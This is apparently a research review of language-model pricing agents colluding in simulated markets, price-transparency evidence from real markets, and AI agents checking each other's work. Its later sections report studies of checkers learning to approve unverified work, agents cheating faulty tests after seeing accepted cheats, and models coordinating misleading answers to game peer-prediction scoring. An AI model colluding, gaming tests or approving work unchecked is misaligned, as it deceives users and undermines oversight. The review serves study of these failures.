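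They also report that prices were 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five, but both figures use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to 1.33 with four and about 1.31 with five, so prices were 23% and 15% above the competitive level for those numbers of sellers. Adding sellers did lower prices, from 2.00 with three to 1.51 with five.

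### Pairs of suppliers that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) paired models from different suppliers and found that this did not reliably disrupt collusion. In the study, two firms choose how much of two goods to produce, and the market then sets the prices. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) introduced this setting and found that language models divided the market, each largely leaving one good to the other.

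Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much the firms specialised and how concentrated each good's production became. The score averaged 2.98 when both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3.22 when they used different ones. This difference is too small to be meaningful with 15 runs per pairing.

The choice of model may have mattered so little in the market with two goods because any firm that notices the difference in costs can see a way to divide the market. Lee's market has no such cue, and only the models' own behavior points to a price to settle on, so Gemini's opening price of 3.00 matters there.

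The score is also a poor measure of harm to buyers. With the costs and demand of the 2024 experiment, two competing firms would together make about 73 units of each good, at a price of about 63. The models in that experiment often settled with one firm making about 80 units of a good and the other about 5, for a total of 85 units at a price of 57.50. Buyers then paid less than under competition, even though the firms had divided the market. The three experiments disagree partly because Lee's measured profit, that of Keppo and colleagues measured price, and the 2024 experiment measured market division.

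### Newer models and what they are shown

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied how sellers used a model rather than which model they used. In their main market the products are identical, so the cheapest seller gets every customer. Buyers kept 15% of the available surplus when agents saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each period. Buyers kept 95% when agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods.

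The researchers tested each change separately in the market of Calvano and colleagues to find out which mattered. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary each roughly halved the excess. Letting the agent name a range of prices with probabilities, instead of a single price, made no difference. Two companies could therefore behave very differently with the same model, or alike with different models if both give the models their rivals' prices.

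More capable models may not compete harder. Bichler and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in a market where the competitive price was about 0.11 and the highest allowed price was 0.36. One seller saw the full history and the other saw a summary. Without reasoning, both charged 0.36 in almost every period and split the profit equally. With reasoning, the market price was still 0.34 in the last 100 periods, but one seller took 96% of the profit by undercutting the other. These are single runs, so they don't show how often either outcome would occur.

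A conventional algorithm did bring down a high price. It used the language model's price to calculate what each of its own possible prices would have earned, kept its price just below the model's, and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. A rival that keeps undercutting may therefore help buyers more than one that merely comes from another supplier.

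### Prompts and rules against collusion

Companies increasingly use one AI model to improve another's instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had GPT-5.2 read the records of two GPT-5.2 sellers and rewrite the strategy advice that both received. After three rounds, the advice included keeping a steady discount relative to the leader and avoiding ties. Total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its monopoly level, including in markets not used to revise the advice. Both sellers used the same advice, as they might if they bought it from one vendor, so the result might differ if rival suppliers each tuned their own agent.

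Other experiments tried to reduce collusion by changing the prompt or the rules, and the table shows the result of each. The index in Garra's experiment uses the same scale as Δ but measures prices instead of profits.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garra | Price index | 0.57 | Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Garra | Price index | 0.57 | Penalty that grows with past overcharging | 0.08 |
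| Garra | Price index | 0.57 | Third seller with random prices | −0.37 |
| Keppo and colleagues | Average price | 2.31 | Instruction to avoid collusion | 1.04 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe market division | 50% | Written ban on collusion | 44% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Runs with severe market division | 50% | Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% |

Telling GPT-5 Mini not to collude had opposite results in two of these experiments. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, it cut its price almost to cost. In the one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, two GPT-5 Mini firms given a written ban divided the market slightly more than before. Perhaps the first instruction was easier to follow because the model could comply by lowering its price, while in the second experiment the model may not classify making mostly what it can make cheaply as collusion.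 A supplier that profits from diversion also has little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

Fines work better, but they depend on knowing what to punish. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fined firms for the same specialisation and concentration that their score measures, so the score was likely to improve. Garra's penalty was calculated from the competitive and monopoly prices, which the experimenter knew. The equivalent figure for an AI agent that beats every benchmark is how much value it could have delivered, which nobody knows. A regulator that knew this wouldn't need to compare the agent with rivals.

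The third seller did not need such knowledge. It chose prices at random around 1.47, the old competitive price, without trying to undercut anyone. Adding it lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.38, but the two original sellers' average price fell much further, from 1.73 to 1.33, so most of the fall came from a change in how they priced. This result supports the entrant test, though it comes from seven runs with one model and one prompt.

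### Do different suppliers behave independently?

Lee's sellers had no contact with each other, but an agent needs more independence than that to serve as a yardstick for another. If one agent delivers less than it could, the other must not be holding back for the same reason or in response to the first. The Gemini and Claude sellers met neither condition. Both models opened far above the monopoly price whoever their rivals were, and each then adjusted to the other until their prices were nearly the same.

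Using one model everywhere can also lead to collusion. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse two sellers that rely on the same model. The model leans towards recommending high prices, and its developer keeps retraining it. Prices become competitive in the long run if the model's answers vary enough, but the sellers can end up colluding if the answers follow its leaning closely. Companies usually want consistent answers, so they could cause collusion while trying to make their product more reliable. Models from different suppliers don't necessarily share the same leaning, but they may.

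A user should therefore give little weight to the number of suppliers and more to whether any of them has a record of breaking away from the others. Someone who could consult only two of Lee's four models would have learned more from DeepSeek and any other model than from Gemini and Claude, although each pair comes from two different companies.

Suppliers of AI agents may also find it harder to adjust to each other than these sellers did, because diversion, unlike prices, is hidden. Agents that could not see their rival's prices usually charged less in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues and of Bichler and colleagues. Detailed comparisons published by users of what each agent delivers help other users choose, but also let each supplier see how much its rivals are holding back.

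## Published prices in the Danish concrete market

In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council, the national antitrust authority, decided to publish the prices that individual concrete firms actually charged. It hoped builders would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. But the firms could also see what their rivals charged, and prices rose.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes how the market worked before the Competition Council began publishing the prices customers actually paid. Concrete keeps for only about two hours in a lorry, so most builders had fewer than five plants to choose from. Firms published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31%, depending on the grade and date. The Council thought this secrecy weakened competition. Economists had long suspected that it strengthened competition,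 because a firm that undercuts its rivals in secret can win an order without starting a price war.

The Council collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions for two standard grades. Roughly once a quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and the average of its five lowest prices. These figures were about three months old when published. Between January and October 1994, the average price of the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by about 2%.

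The rise was largest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, where the two biggest firms had plants 2 kilometres apart. The first figures came out in April 1994, and by July prices at the four plants serving the city had risen by 20 to 25%. At first the plants' prices had differed by up to 30% from their average, but by late 1995 they were within about 2 to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

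### Testing other explanations

Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions that the Council left out, so they checked other possible causes one at a time.

Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, they produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely changed in 1994, and cement became cheaper. A local building boom doesn't explain the jump in Aarhus either. According to the study's *Supplementary Materials*, the floor area of new building projects rose by 23% there between the first and second quarters of 1994, compared with 75% nationally.

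The best evidence that publication mattered comes from the concrete grades whose prices the Council did not publish. The working-paper version found that their prices moved in line with prices in general, whereas strong demand should have raised the price of every grade. Builders who used these grades therefore escaped most of the increase. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much.

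None of this proves tacit collusion, because a firm might also have stopped giving large discounts to keep its other customers from reading about them and asking for the same. That would have raised prices even if no firm feared punishment by its rivals. The Council stopped publishing the figures in December 1996, after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

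### Fuel in Chile and Germany, food in Israel

In 2012 Chile began requiring fuel stations to post their prices on a government website within 15 minutes of any change. The site covered Santiago first and the rest of the country over the next four months. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compared stations that had joined with stations that had not yet joined, and found that the website raised margins by about 9%. The estimate stayed between 8 and 11% when any one city was left out.

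The effect varied by area, with margins rising by about 12% in the poorest areas and falling by 4% in the richest. Records from a price-search app suggest that differences in searching explain this, because margins were lower where people searched most, but the records don't distinguish drivers from station managers checking on their rivals. Luco estimates that a driver who always chose the cheapest nearby station would save between $8 and $38 a year, while the average station gained about $27,000.

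Germany introduced a similar rule for fuel stations in 2013. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, used French stations as a control group and found that the rule made petrol 2.7% cheaper and diesel 1.8% cheaper. They argue that petrol prices fell more because petrol drivers had known less about prices and so learned more from the rule. Petrol drivers cover about half the distance that diesel drivers do, so they had less reason to look up prices before. Prices fell further where local radio stations began to announce the cheapest places to fill up.

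German fuel companies learned very little about each other from the rule, because the large ones already had their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day. Montag gives this as one reason Germany avoided Denmark's result. Estimates of the benefit vary. Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, found that margins fell by 1 to 2 cents a litre. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that prices fell by 2 to 3 cents. An earlier comparison across 27 European countries found that prices rose.

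Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise their prices only once a day, at noon, which makes the cheapest time to buy easy to predict. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no clear effect on diesel. The study covers only four weeks during an energy crisis and has no control group. The rule also restricts pricing directly, so its effects are weak evidence about transparency.

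In Israel, supermarket chains have had to publish the price of every item in every store since May 2015. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, compared the affected products with four other groups:

- the same products in the chains' online shops, which already showed prices
- other products whose prices the national consumer council already tracked
- similar products in drugstores, which were exempt from the rule
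- similar products in small grocery shops, which were also exempt.

Prices fell by 4 to 5% relative to these groups, mostly at chains that had been expensive. Shoppers rarely visited the price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data to compare the chains across hundreds of items, and discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. A faithful supplier of AI agents could likewise advertise its results on an independent test, and most users would not need to study the scores themselves.

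Published prices therefore seem to help when buyers learn more from them than sellers do, and act on what they learn. Israeli supermarkets could already see each other's prices in store, and German fuel companies were already monitoring each other's pump prices. Danish concrete firms learned of previously secret discounts, while builders got three-month-old averages that no firm had to honour. But a good early result may not last. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where fuel stations had to report the next day's prices to the authorities and took twelve years to learn to coordinate through these reports.

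### Diversion that nobody can see

Research on prices applies only in part to AI agents. A builder knows what she pays for concrete, even if her supplier's competitors don't, but the user of an AI agent doesn't know how much value it diverts from her.

If nobody can see diversion, a supplier that stops diverting gives up income and wins no users. Each supplier therefore diverts as much as it can without driving its users away, whatever its rivals do, so suppliers have no need to collude. The collusion index can't be calculated here, because the competitive and monopoly profits are the same and the formula divides by zero.

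The model that Montag and colleagues use for fuel prices shows how comparisons could change this. Suppose two or more equally capable suppliers can each divert up to 100 from a user. A share $\phi$ of users compare all the agents and choose the one that diverts least, while the rest pick an agent at random. No supplier can settle on a fixed amount, because a rival could divert slightly less and win every user who compares. The suppliers vary the amount unpredictably instead, and the average user loses

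$$100\,(1-\phi).$$

She loses 100 if nobody compares, 80 if a fifth of users do, and 50 if half do. Users who don't compare also lose less than before, though more than those who do.

Comparisons thus make loyalty profitable, but they also give suppliers a reason to collude, since all of them would earn more if they all kept diverting 100. If one supplier diverts less and its rivals see the results as soon as users do, they can punish it before it gains much.

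### How quickly rivals must notice

In the simple model of tacit collusion, rivals respond to a deviation after one period. Suppose instead that they notice it after $T$ periods. A supplier that diverts slightly less than the others then wins all the users and earns almost the whole joint profit $\pi$ for $T$ periods, and nothing after that:

$$\pi\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{T-1}) = \pi\,\frac{1-\delta^T}{1-\delta}.$$

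Staying in line is still worth $\pi/(N(1-\delta))$, so restraint holds if

$$\delta^T \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, two suppliers can tolerate a lag of 13 periods, because $0.95^{13}$ is 0.51 and $0.95^{14}$ is 0.49. Four suppliers can tolerate a lag of 5.

The table also gives the longest lag in calendar time. The third column assumes that suppliers discount future profit only at an interest rate of 10% a year. The last column adds a 50% chance each year that something else, such as a new model or a newcomer, ends the arrangement.

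| Suppliers | Longest lag with δ = 0.95 | With 10% interest | With 10% interest and a 50% yearly chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 periods | 7.3 years | 10.5 months |
| 3 | 7 periods | 4.3 years | 6.2 months |
| 4 | 5 periods | 3.0 years | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 2 periods | 1.1 years | 1.6 months |

A delay of three months, as in Denmark, would not stop a handful of suppliers from colluding in either case. Spector notes that several real cartels operated even though their members had to wait about a year for reliable figures on each other's sales. Delays are more promising in a fast-changing market with many suppliers.

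Having more users compare agents does not change the condition in this model. If only a fifth of users compare, a supplier that stops colluding can win only that fifth, but it also loses less from the competition that follows, and the two effects cancel. More comparison therefore helps users if suppliers compete, but doesn't by itself make them compete. Erdemli (2025) similarly found, when modelling a fuel market, that margins fell as more drivers became informed, but the major brands went on coordinating as much as before. In Luco's model, by contrast, stations differ in location and quality, and the prices they can sustain together fall as more drivers become informed.

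The calculation also assumes that suppliers can't tell from their own sales that a rival has deviated. A supplier that lost all its users overnight would notice immediately, even if nobody published anything. Secrecy is more useful when users switch slowly, or when sales fluctuate so much that a supplier can't tell a rival's better offer from bad luck.

### Who should see the results

Whether it helps to keep a comparison from suppliers depends on what they already know. A supplier can open an account with a rival and give its agent test tasks, much as German stations checked each other's pumps. If suppliers already do this thoroughly, publishing the comparison mostly informs users, and there is a strong case for it. But suppliers may learn less from their own tests if agents treat some users differently from others, or if only real purchases pay a commission. Independent results from real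 users could then show suppliers how their rivals' agents actually behave, as the Council's invoices showed concrete firms what their rivals actually charged. Albaek and colleagues doubt that a trade association could have supplied the same information, because a firm that gives secret discounts has good reason to misreport them.

One option is to publish only the best results. *Market transparency and consumer search* (2024) estimates that German drivers would spend 1.5% less if price websites listed only the cheapest 20% of stations instead of all of them. For AI agents, a list of the best agents for each task would make suppliers compete for a place on it and hide how far behind the others were. However, it would still show rivals when a supplier had stopped colluding, and users of unlisted agents wouldn't learn how much they were losing. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half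 of fuel stations, and Bernhardt and colleagues found that its transparency measures eventually raised petrol prices.

Aggregate scores hide more detail. An average for all suppliers could show whether agents as a group were improving, but it would not help a user choose one. An overall score for each supplier would, but if an agent is loyal about flights and disloyal about insurance, its score could mislead someone who only books flights. Rivals would see from the overall scores that a supplier had improved, but not on which tasks.

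But less detail can sometimes help firms collude. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes a graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator and secretly entered their sales, so that everyone saw only the total. In their model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others'. Detailed figures would show a firm when a rival's market was most profitable to enter, so the agreement is easier to keep without them. If suppliers of AI agents divided up tasks in a similar way, seeing only aggregate scores might help them keep to the division.

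Delaying publication lets a supplier that becomes more loyal win users before its rivals can see why, but only if users can learn of the change sooner. If users have to wait for the same report, the supplier's reward is delayed too. Old results may also be useless if the supplier has since updated its agent.

Cutting off only some suppliers from their rivals' prices can backfire. Five fuel chains in Melbourne used a private platform that showed them each other's prices every 15 to 30 minutes. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war*, the Australian competition authority got one of them, Coles, to leave in 2016, and margins then rose by 50%. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that a firm that can't see its rivals' prices in effect commits to its own prices, which can weaken competition.

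Private tests give rivals the least information. A user compares two agents on her own tasks, moves her business to the better one and tells nobody. But she pays for every test herself, rarely has enough tasks to rule out luck, and can't warn anyone else. A consumer organisation could reduce these problems by pooling its members' results and telling each member only which agent to use for her next task. Suppliers could join under false names, but each account would reveal only a few recommendations. The members would have to trust the organisation without seeing its data, and a loyal supplier would have no published result to advertise. Israel's discount chains advertised such results to reach shoppers who never compared prices themselves.

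## AI models that check each other's work

When results are too noisy or arrive too slowly to compare, a user can ask one supplier's model to judge what another supplier's agent did. For example, a user looking for a flat can show a second model the flats her agent found, the messages it sent and the lease it recommends, and ask whether the agent missed a better choice. This second model, or *checker*, judges the agent's decision rather than its outcome, so it can help after a single task.

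A rival supplier has a commercial reason to find faults in the first supplier's work, because it wants to win the customer. But if both suppliers earn the same commissions, the rival's model may add little as a checker, since the commissions give both suppliers the same incentive. The checking model may also unintentionally make the same mistake as the first supplier's agent, or approve the work without really checking it.

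### Drexler's case that AIs need not collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. He thinks whether such systems would collude against humans depends on how people arrange them, though many people assume collusion is inevitable. Collusion is harder among many dissimilar systems with different histories and opposed aims. It is also harder if the systems communicate little, cannot see each other's actions and do not interact repeatedly, and especially if a single defector can expose the rest.

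In Drexler's design, some models compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and humans choose among the plans. Each model is a fixed copy that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards, so it can't build a relationship with the others. Drexler considers this practical because developers already have good reasons to use diverse models and independent critics. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, not that any group of AIs would be safe.

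The usual objection is that if twenty systems much smarter than humans would all gain by cooperating, humans are unlikely to invent rules that stop them. The systems might not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would do and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives one reason this might work, which is that biases differ from thinker to thinker, so thinkers reason more alike as their reasoning improves. If so, systems with different training could still end up thinking alike.

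This objection assumes that the systems have goals that cooperation would serve, and that they can predict each other accurately. Being good at answering questions doesn't guarantee either. Still, Drexler's conditions are hard to meet. A user with one agent and one checker has only two systems, and their suppliers probably trained them on much of the same text. Limiting communication may not prevent collusion, since models from Google and Anthropic kept prices high in Lee's simulated market although their only contact was through prices. Nobody can yet test the argument on superhuman systems, but researchers can test how independent today's models are and what makes them stop checking each other.

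### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It used two public collections of test results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covering 349 models and 12,032 questions. In the first, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

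Even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A checker that is less capable than the user's agent could therefore flag correct work as well as miss errors.

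Accurate models often agree because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that corrects for this. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they instead agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

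Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. The study doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Establishing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

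### How much a second judge adds

Suppose a user asks two judges whether a lease is fair, and each is wrong with probability $e$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The chance that both are wrong is

$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e).$$

The table shows what this means for judges that are each wrong 10% of the time.

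| Error correlation | Both wrong | Judges agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 85.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 92.1% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

A user who relies on one judge is misled 10% of the time. If a second, independent judge agrees with the first, the chance that both are wrong drops to 1.2%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, that chance drops only to 6.6%, even though the judges agree more often and so seem more reliable.

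Both correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The lower one is the average in a panel of ten judges built from five small open-weight models. The higher one is the average for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The three models came from different companies and were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

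Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges. A panel of $n$ judges is worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, the three leading models are worth 1.4 judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1.8. (The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how often a majority vote is right.)

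Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The leading models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between the leading models' errors and those of small open-weight models was 0.07. Adding five of these small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of cases about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%. A weaker judge therefore helps only if its independence makes up for its extra mistakes.

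Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. No vote could have produced the right answer to those problems, because no model had given it. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

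Shared errors may be even more common in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is probably bad luck, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research, whose questions may have been more or less predictable.

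### Checkers that stop checking

A checker can also learn to approve work without the evidence it is supposed to require. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied this with pairs of models that repeatedly reviewed each other's code analysis. The rules allowed a model to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log of how the partner had done it. The complete log was always too large for the message channel, so the rules always required rejection. But the models earned points for correctly judging whether the work was right. Because the work usually was right, accepting it usually earned points.

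*PROVE* (2026) explains why a reward like this encourages blind approval. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the partner's work is right with probability $p$. Accepting without evidence earns $2p-1$ on average, and rejecting earns $1-2p$, so accepting is better whenever $p$ is above one half. If accepting bad work costs an extra penalty $\lambda$, accepting is better when

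$$p > \frac{2+\lambda}{4+\lambda}.$$

For work that is right 90% of the time, the extra penalty would have to be at least 16 points to make blind approval unattractive. The more reliable the agent is, the harder it is to motivate a checker to look for its mistakes.

Cahyono saved each pair's history once each model had accepted the other's work twice, then restarted the pair from that history under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both models in a pair accepted each other's work without the required log.

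| What changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Models told that the reward had ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continued, with a penalty and an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ended and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never did this, so the reward was needed to start the habit. The models' memory then kept it going without the reward, which supports Drexler's preference for checkers that remember nothing. Wiping only part of the memory usually left the habit in place.

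Replacing one of the two models didn't reliably solve the problem either. Without the reward, the replacement always followed the rules, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, the replacement soon began accepting it too. When the replacement came from a different company, mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. In pairs of the same two models with no history, it arose in 38 of 90 runs. A user who replaces a lax checker with a rival company's model should therefore also check what she is rewarding.

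Fixing the message channel did work. When complete logs could get through, the models accepted their partner's work in only 2 of the 135 cases where it contained planted faults. This suggests that they had learned to treat a summary as good enough, rather than losing the ability to check or becoming loyal to their partners.

Cahyono calls the habit collusion, and some pairs did explicitly agree to accept summaries. But checkers were usually rewarded for approving regardless of what their partners did, so much of it resembles uncoordinated diversion, where rivals respond to the same incentive. The checkers also couldn't follow their instructions without rejecting good work, which makes the habit more understandable than it would be in a checker that had all the evidence. The lesson for users is to give the checker the agent's full record, and to reward it for evidence rather than for a verdict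 that is usually right.

### The spread of cheating

A model can become more likely to cheat just from seeing another model cheat without penalty. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the fault or submit honest code anyway, but their instructions forbade cheating to pass the test.

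Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96% under instructions that made cheating more common to begin with, and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude's result may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

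Cheating spread between agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced overall cheating on the first problem from 30% to 12% after three rounds.

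The agents may have copied cheats because they took the accepted label as a sign that the rule didn't really apply, or because they learned from the teammate's work how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. Both reasons probably mattered, since agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones, but still copied many that were rejected.

The effect also had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, so they don't show that a checker would start excusing hidden commissions after seeing another checker do so. Still,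 it would be sensible for each checker to give its opinion before seeing what the others approved.

### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

If a user can't tell whether a checker is right, she can't easily reward it for being right. *Peer prediction* is meant to solve this by scoring an answer on how much it helps predict someone else's answer to the same question. For example, if two people read a lease honestly, each one's answer should predict the other's fairly well because both are based on the text, while a made-up answer is less useful for predicting theirs.

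A third model, called the *expert*, makes the predictions. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used to test and train language models, A's score for helping to predict B's answer is

$$\ln P(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \ln P(\text{B's answer}).$$

Suppose half of all leases contain an unfair fee, and models A and B each judge a lease correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The expert gives a 50% chance that B will report a fee before it sees A's answer. If A reports one, the chance rises to 68%, because the two agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). With scores multiplied by 100, A gets 30.7 points when B agrees and loses 44.6 when B disagrees.

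Every row of the table assumes that the expert expects honest answers. In the last two rows, half of the landlords pay commissions to both suppliers, and the commissions are unrelated to whether a lease is fair.

| A's answers | B's answers | How often they agree | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 6.6 |
| Random | Honest | 50% | −6.9 |
| Opposite of what A believes | Honest | 32% | −20.5 |
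| Opposite of what A believes | Opposite of what B believes | 68% | 6.6 |
| Fee reported only if the landlord pays no commission | Same rule as A | 100% | 30.7 |
| Honest | Fee reported only if the landlord pays no commission | 50% | −6.9 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too. The expert only needs to know how the answers tend to correlate, not which leases are fair, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

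Qiu and colleagues tested this with an expert of 135 million parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Further training that favoured answers with high peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. This training worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

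They also tested how well scores separated honest models from copies told to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the size of the expert. This is encouraging for a user whose agent is more capable than any checker she trusts. However, the models were small by current standards, and the deceptive ones followed instructions to deceive rather than finding their own strategy.

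Coordinated answers are a more serious problem, as the last three rows of the table show. If both models reverse their answers, they score as well as if both were honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of these methods, honesty can never score strictly higher than this kind of coordinated relabelling. If both models answer according to who pays commissions, they score almost five times as much as honest models. If an expert learned this pattern, A's answer would predict B's perfectly and the score would rise to 69.3.

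The models wouldn't need to agree on this rule. If both suppliers want to protect the landlords that pay them, their models may answer this way independently, and a model that started telling the truth would lose points. Peer prediction would then reward shared diversion. Deliberate coordination can also be easy. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that colluders who all follow the same rule only need to look once, anonymously, at a public source that describes it.

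Some safeguards catch only the simplest patterns. The payment scheme in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) pays nothing if everyone gives the same answer to every task. That would stop two models from always reporting that a lease is fair, but it would miss the commission rule, under which they report a fee half the time. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover deception by a single participant and that collusion needs further research.

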